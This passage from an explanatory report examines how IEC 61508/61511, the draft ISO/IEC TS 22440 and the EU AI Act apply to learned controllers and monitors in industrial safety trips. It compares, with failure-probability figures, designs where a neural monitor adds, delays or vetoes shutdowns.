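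IEC has included these classes in the draft third edition of IEC 61508. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the draft applies to class I algorithms as it stands, but to class II algorithms only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. TS 22440 covers the same three uses as TR 5469, but its first part sets requirements, as the title in Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1* indicates.

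TS 22440 was still a draft at the last recorded stage. The comment period on its third part, a set of worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's entry in Serbia's standards catalogue, *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. Until the requirements are final, a class II monitor has no complete route to certification under the new edition.

The new edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Its hardware part reached the final-text stage on 29 May 2026, according to DPS's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, an entry in Albania's standards catalogue. iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) and *prEN IEC 61508-3:2025* (2025) list 7 and 14 September 2026 as the planned publication dates for the general and software parts. Neither entry confirms publication, so designers need to check which edition is in force before citing one.

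### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in the operation of roads, digital infrastructure, or water, gas, heating or electricity supplies. These obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Obligations for critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law start on 2 August 2028.

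Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act.

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Whether a learned controller that saves energy qualifies could therefore depend on what happens when it fails.

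The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued in May before the amendment, take a narrower view of infrastructure under the high-risk rules. An AI system would count only if it performs one of six safety functions, such as detecting dangerous conditions, triggering a safe stop or supervising another safety system. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

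The draft covers only operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. It excludes oil facilities and the nuclear parts of power stations, which have their own regulators. The infrastructure rules would therefore not cover a fuel depot like Buncefield or most chemical plants. The Act could still apply to these sites through a product, because its list of product laws includes those on pressure equipment. The Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission will instead set requirements for it under machinery law.

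The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems if their provider manages risks, keeps technical documentation and completes a conformity assessment. People must be able to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt. The Act mentions backup or fail-safe plans as a way to make a system robust, but it sets no limit on prediction error.

### A learned controller behind a conventional trip

The effect of these rules depends on how the learned component can affect the trip. In the Los Alamos example described earlier, the shutdown function had a failure probability of 0.002 for its sensors and logic and 0.005 for its valve. The table compares different ways of adding a learned monitor to that function.

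| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional trip alone | 0.007 | SIL 2 |
| Monitor can only add trips, and never works | 0.007 | SIL 2 |
| Monitor can only add trips, and catches half of what the sensors and logic miss | 0.006 | SIL 2 |
| Monitor can veto trips, and wrongly blocks 1 real demand in 100 | 0.017 | SIL 1 |
| Monitor can veto trips, and wrongly blocks 1 real demand in 10 | 0.106 | Below SIL 1 |

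Putting a learned controller behind a conventional trip leaves the 0.007 unchanged, provided the controller cannot alter the trip or damage any valve they share. This design is the easiest to certify because engineers can claim SIL 2 for the trip without proving anything about the neural network.

They do have to justify how often the controller will need the trip. IEC 61511 does not let designers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. At that rate, with no other protection, the trip would fail to prevent an accident about once in 1,600 years. If the learned controller runs closer to the limits and needs the trip every year, the interval falls to about 140 years. Restoring the 1,600-year interval would require a SIL 3 trip.

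Switching to the failsafe when the model's predictions go wrong can reduce demands on the safety trip, because it removes the learned controller before the plant reaches the trip point. Engineers can check whether it does by counting those demands over several years. Until they have that record, they should not assume a lower demand rate.

The design also fits the December 2025 guidance, apart from the advice to limit active control without a person. The design's status under the AI Act is less certain. The Commission's draft excludes a system that forecasts electricity demand because other equipment handles the core safety functions, and a provider could make the same argument for a controller behind a trip. But the controller, unlike the forecasting system, operates valves. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can qualify as high-risk because of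 the consequences of its failure, whatever its purpose. It is still unclear how much the trip counts in that assessment.

### A learned monitor that can only add trips

A monitor that uses the twin's forecast can be designed so that it can trip the plant but cannot block the conventional trip. The plant is then as well protected as before, even if the monitor misses every danger. The strongest reason for allowing this design is that it can improve safety without a trustworthy estimate of the neural network's failure rate. Designers can keep the SIL 2 claim for the conventional trip, leave the monitor out of the risk-reduction claim, and treat any protection it adds as extra.

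That argument holds only if people treat the conventional trip as though the monitor did not exist. At Buncefield, one device was unreliable, so staff relied more on another that was often out of service. If a plant tests its trip less often because it has a learned monitor, it loses protection that the monitor may not replace.

The main objection is that the monitor will cause spurious trips, which can be far more frequent than real emergencies. These trips cost money, and they are also a safety problem because shutting down and restarting a plant has its own risks. In the table's example, catching half of what the sensors and logic miss lowers the failure probability by 0.001. If there is a real demand once every ten years, this prevents one accident every 10,000 years. If one restart in 10,000 leads to an equally serious accident, one spurious trip a year cancels the benefit.

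The benefit could be larger than this, because a model-error monitor may also detect dangers for which the plant has no limit trip. Engineers can measure how often the monitor would trip falsely by running it in shadow mode before they connect it to the valve. Three years without a false trip would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is at most about one a year.

On balance, the design is worth allowing where a shutdown is safe and the operator has set and tested a limit on spurious trips. Where shutdowns are dangerous, as on a power grid, the monitor should hand control to a conventional controller and leave tripping to fixed rules. A false alarm then reduces efficiency somewhat but does not disconnect the plant.

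The AI Act may discourage this design in the sectors it covers. A monitor that triggers a safe stop closely matches one of the Commission's six safety functions, so it would probably be high-risk, though having the conventional trip as a backup might count in its favour. The Commission excludes a tool that only warns grid operators of likely outages, partly because the tool does not act by itself. A water company could therefore take on more obligations by adding a monitor than by running an energy-saving controller without one. Exempting all such monitors would go too far, since the Iberian blackout showed that unnecessary trips can also endanger the public.

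### A learned monitor that can delay or veto a trip

A monitor that could veto trips might prevent some spurious ones, such as a shutdown triggered by a faulty sensor. But every real demand would then have to pass through the learned component, and its errors would add directly to the failure probability. The example would stay within SIL 2 only if the monitor wrongly blocked no more than about 3 in 1,000 real demands. Supporting that figure by testing would take about 1,000 demands without a wrong veto.

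The monitor's errors are also likely to come during real emergencies, which are rare and often unlike the training data. A monitor that is right on 999 of 1,000 ordinary days may do much worse in an emergency, so its record in normal operation is poor evidence for giving it a veto.

Under IEC 61511, a component that can stop a shutdown function from acting is part of that function and must meet the function's integrity level. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 would also require a class II neural network to comply with TS 22440. The nine agencies list the bypassing of safety processes among the significant risks of AI in operational technology, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. In the sectors the AI Act covers, a monitor with a veto would very probably be high-risk because of both its purpose and the consequences of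 its failure.

Letting a learned monitor briefly delay a trip is easier to defend than letting it veto one, provided a conventional timer limits the delay. In Los Alamos's example, the shutdown had to finish within 30 seconds, and the sensors, logic and valve needed 25. A learned monitor could delay the trip for up to 5 seconds while it checked for a faulty sensor, and the timer would then trip the plant regardless of the monitor's output. A full 5-second delay would still meet the deadline but leave no margin for a slow valve.
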